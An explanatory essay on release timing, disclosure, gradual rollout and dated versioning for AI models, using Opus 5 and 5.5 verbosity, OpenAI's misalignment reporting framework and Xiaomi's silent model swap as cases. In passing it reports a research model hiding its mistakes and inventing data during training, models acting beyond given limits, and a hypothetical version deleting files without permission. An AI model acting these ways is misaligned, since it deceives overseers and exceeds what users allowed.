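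Opus 5 was probably worth having in the meantime. It cost the same as Opus 4.8, according to Willison (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that business customers had criticised the more powerful Fable 5 for using so many tokens that some exhausted their budgets. Anthropic said Opus 5 came close to Fable 5's capabilities at half the price. For those customers, waiting would have meant another two months of higher bills or a weaker model. But these comparisons leave out the time people spent reviewing Opus 5's output, so they don't give the full value of v.

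Most of Opus 5's overelaboration was reversible, and Anthropic could offer a replacement because it runs the model on its own servers. The exceptions were conversations with people in distress, which the company addressed in its own app before release.

It is unknown whether the release delayed the correction. It may have helped, since users seem to have raised one of the problems. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Anthropic described communication as a concern for users of Opus 5, which fits the complaints about opaque phrasing that the company addressed in Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's staff had noticed the long replies and repeated checks before Opus 5 came out, so the company didn't need a public release to find those. Opus 5.5 also brought many other improvements, so 60 days is not an estimate of how long it takes to correct one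 habit.

### Did Opus 5.5 overelaborate less?

Clearer phrasing and less unnecessary output are separate improvements. The evidence suggests that Opus 5.5 overelaborates less than Opus 5 in long coding tasks, but not that its chat replies are shorter.

In one test that Help Net Security describes, Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. An engineer at the legal software company Clio let Opus 5.5 work unattended for over 18 hours and found its code comments short and useful, whereas Opus 5's had been long. Deloitte Consulting reported that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting caught 72% of known bugs and produced far less output than Opus 5 at high effort, which caught 56%.

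Scope expansion may have declined as well. Anthropic asked both models to reduce loading times on every page of a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its other recent models to act outside the limits it is given.

Much of this evidence comes from early testers, and developers tend to publish the favourable accounts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quoted a customer who found that model's responses "clearer and more concise" than its predecessor's, even though Anthropic's guide described its replies as long by default. The token savings could also come from greater skill, since a model that finds the right fix sooner needs fewer attempts. Repeating the protein-design campaign with Opus 5.5 would be the most direct test of whether the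 self-verification loops have gone, but we don't know of anyone who has done this.

The leaderboard site Arena found that the average chat reply grew about 6%, from 453 words for Opus 5 to 481 for Opus 5.5. menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* reports that sentences became 17% shorter between the two models, from 12.14 words to 10.03. Opus 5.5 therefore wrote about 48 sentences per reply, compared with about 37 for Opus 5. It used 95% fewer em dashes but many more cautious words such as "probably".

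Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* adds that Opus 5.5 was the wordiest Opus model in the comparison, although 10 of the 12 style measures moved in the direction Arena considers better. The data came from August and September, so users may have asked the two models different questions. Some of the extra words may also have been useful.

Reading 28 additional words takes about eight seconds at 200 words a minute, and shorter sentences may save that much time. The increase hardly matters to users, but it matters to the argument about timing, because if Anthropic had held Opus 5 back for these 60 days to shorten its chat replies, the replies would have ended up slightly longer on this measure.

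### The cost of changing a model that people know

Every correction also creates work for people who have adapted to the old behaviour. Their prompts may suppress a habit that the new version no longer has, or may cause harm in the new version, as old verification instructions did in Opus 5. Adopters who ran Opus 5 with its thinking mode switched off also have to recheck their costs and response times, because Opus 5.5 can't run that way.

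Unannounced changes are worse because adopters don't know they need to check anything. After the Opus 4.7 episode, a commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one. Another pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with a model directly, but an automated process may carry an error through several later tasks before anyone sees it.

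If a company has 20 important prompts and takes 30 minutes to recheck each one, checking a new version takes 10 hours. Monthly corrections would therefore take 120 hours of checking a year, while quarterly corrections would take 40. A developer can reasonably release corrections to minor habits together, while correcting a serious fault immediately.

### Disclosure at an early release

A developer that releases a model with a known tendency should at least tell adopters how often the tendency occurs, on which tasks, what reduces it and when a correction is likely. OpenAI has set deadlines for disclosing a more serious kind of fault, misalignment, which here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. On 16 September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

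Under the framework, any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and its safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, which may well include the most serious ones.

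OpenAI intends to publish reports even when it hasn't fully explained or corrected the behaviour, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. This improves on its previous practice. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had put them in a new model's system card. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the six incidents to October 2025, 11 months before the public heard about it.

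The framework would need some changes to cover overelaboration. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) notes that all six cases came from unreleased research models or training runs. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to itself during training to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Scope expansion might qualify if the model ignored an explicit limit, but ordinary verbosity probably wouldn't. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. A single case is enough to alert people to a model that hides its mistakes, but an adopter concerned about unnecessary additions to patches needs to know how often the model makes them.

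The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases to publish. The company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

### Gradual rollout and a rollback trigger

Unlike disclosure, a gradual rollout limits the damage if the tendency turns out to be worse than the developer thought. Each stage has to last long enough for the developer to learn something from it. The developer could start with 1% of users for a week and expand only if the results were acceptable.

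Waiting for users to complain is too slow a way to find problems after release. Anthropic began investigating reports about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. A developer should therefore measure the old model's behaviour before the launch, then track the same things in the new model, such as the length of replies, unrequested changes and checks repeated after the work is finished. The sample should include automated work, because there may be nobody watching it.

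A rollback trigger is a result, chosen before the launch, that makes the developer restore the old version. Suppose a developer expects unrequested changes in 10% of patches and checks 400 patches a day. If the true rate is 10%, the daily figure will exceed 13% by chance about once every 44 days. If one such day were enough to trigger a rollback, about half of 30-day rollouts would end in a false alarm. Requiring two such days in a row reduces that to under 2%. If the true rate were 15%, this rule would still trigger a rollback within the first two days about three times in four.

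The developer also has to keep the old version running and save the prompts and settings that worked with it. An adopter can set its own trigger, but can act on it only if the old version is still available.

### Dated versions

Three days after launching MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it with a version meant to reduce repetition but kept the same API name, which software uses to request the model. The new version took over at 6 a.m. China time on 25 September 2026, and Xiaomi documented the change in a technical post on 27 September, according to Wu and colleagues.

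With the quick replacement, everyone who used the service got the correction without doing anything. But an adopter that had tested the model on 24 September was using a different one the next day, under the same name. If the adopter's results changed, it could easily have looked for the cause in its own software. The correction may have been an improvement for nearly everyone, but adopters could check this by running the two versions side by side only if Xiaomi kept the old one available.

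Xiaomi had previously changed MiMo-V2-Flash without renaming it. Its update log records these changes, including the update that shortened the model's output by 14% to 30%. An adopter whose work resembled the AIME25 problems might have preferred the longer, more accurate version. Xiaomi promises in *Model Deprecation* to give advance notice of a model's retirement by text message, email or its website. After the switch, requests for the old model automatically go to the new one, at the new model's price.

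A developer can offer both quick corrections and stability by giving each version a dated name and keeping a general name that always points to the newest one. ByteDance does something similar, according to Wu and colleagues. Its Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro has a version dated 15 September, and customers can separately choose a service whose model keeps changing. A hospital that has spent weeks testing a model could stay on the dated version until it has tested the next one, while someone who uses the model to draft emails could get each correction as it arrives.

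Developers shouldn't keep dated versions available forever, though. If a developer discovers that an old version deletes files without permission, it should withdraw that version quickly, even if some adopters haven't finished testing its replacement. If the old version's only problem is that its answers are too long, the developer can leave it running for months and let adopters move when they are ready.
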